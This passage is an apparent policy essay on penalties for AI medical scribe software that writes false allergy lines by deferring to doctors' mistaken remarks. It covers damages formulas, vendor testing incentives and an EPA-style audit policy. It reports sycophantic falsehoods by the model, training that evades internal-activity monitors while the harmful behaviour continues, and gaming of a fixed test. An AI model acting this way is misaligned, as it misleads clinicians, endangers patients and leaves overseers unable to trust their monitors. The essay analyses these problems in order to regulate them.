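The best argument for a larger penalty is that a repeated contradiction points to a cause the developer can fix. One false allergy line might be a random error, but if a doctor's mistaken remark reliably makes the software drop the right line, something in its training or design is making it defer to the doctor. Further training can reduce such deference, as in the drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues, though it makes the software somewhat less useful. A vendor that leaves the fault unfixed puts every later patient at risk, and a larger penalty might prompt it to act when ordinary compensation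 did not.

Falsehoods of this kind may also escape detection more often. Because the output matches what the doctor already believed, nobody has much reason to question it, and after an injury everyone may blame the doctor. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1998 how damages should respond when some wrongdoers escape:

total damages = H / p

Damages can be set by dividing the harm by the probability that the defendant has to pay for it. If a vendor pays for only half of the $1 million injuries it causes, each award needs to be $2 million for the vendor to bear the full cost. This rule supports higher damages for errors that are hard to detect, whether or not the model knew they were false, because a plausible invention can be as hard to detect as a sycophantic falsehood.

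The main argument against a special penalty is that companies may stop looking for faults. Suppose a vendor expects to pay $10 million in compensation if it does nothing about a suspected fault, and $1 million if it finds and fixes the fault. The table shows what the vendor would pay under four rules, excluding the cost of testing.

| Rule | Doesn't test | Tests and fixes the fault | Tests but leaves the fault |
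|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Double if the vendor's tests reveal a knowing falsehood | $10 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Double for that, and also for failing to test | $20 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Double for failing to test or to report the result | $20 million | $1 million | $10 million if it reports |

Under the second rule, a vendor gains from testing only if it thinks it has better than a 53% chance of fixing the fault. A less confident vendor does better not to test, which is bad for patients because even a one-in-three chance of a fix would have made testing worthwhile. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not apply to a vendor that never planned to test.

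A penalty that depends on a probe could also encourage vendors to train the model until the probe stopped flagging it, without making its notes any more accurate. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' internal activity can be altered to evade monitors that read it while the harmful behaviour continues. If vendors did this, regulators would lose a research tool that now works tolerably well, and vendors could present a clean probe result as proof of honesty.

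A duty to test addresses the first problem by penalizing vendors that don't check their software for faults. A legislature could require scribe vendors to run a standard set of records through their software, with and without a doctor's mistaken remark, and report how often the draft contradicts the record. The test would not require probes, and its results would show whether the fault exists and whether it persists, which is most of the evidence needed for a heavier penalty. The results would also provide the performance data that the AMA wants developers to disclose.

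A weakness of the fourth rule in the table is that a vendor could report a fault, pay ordinary compensation and keep selling. The US Environmental Protection Agency has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Under its audit policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid most of the penalty if it reports and corrects the violation, normally within 21 and 60 days respectively. The policy doesn't cover repeat violations or those that have caused serious harm. A medical version could protect a vendor that reported false allergy lines and fixed them before anyone was hurt, but not one that reported them and delayed fixing them.

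Vendors would still have an incentive to focus on the required test and neglect everything else. If the test covered only allergies, a model could pass and still defer to doctors' mistakes about doses. The tester would need to keep some cases secret and change them often. Someone would also have to receive the reports, and a legislature would have to name a regulator for scribes that fall outside the FDA's device rules. Other hospitals using the product should see the results, or each may learn of a fault only when one of its own patients is injured.
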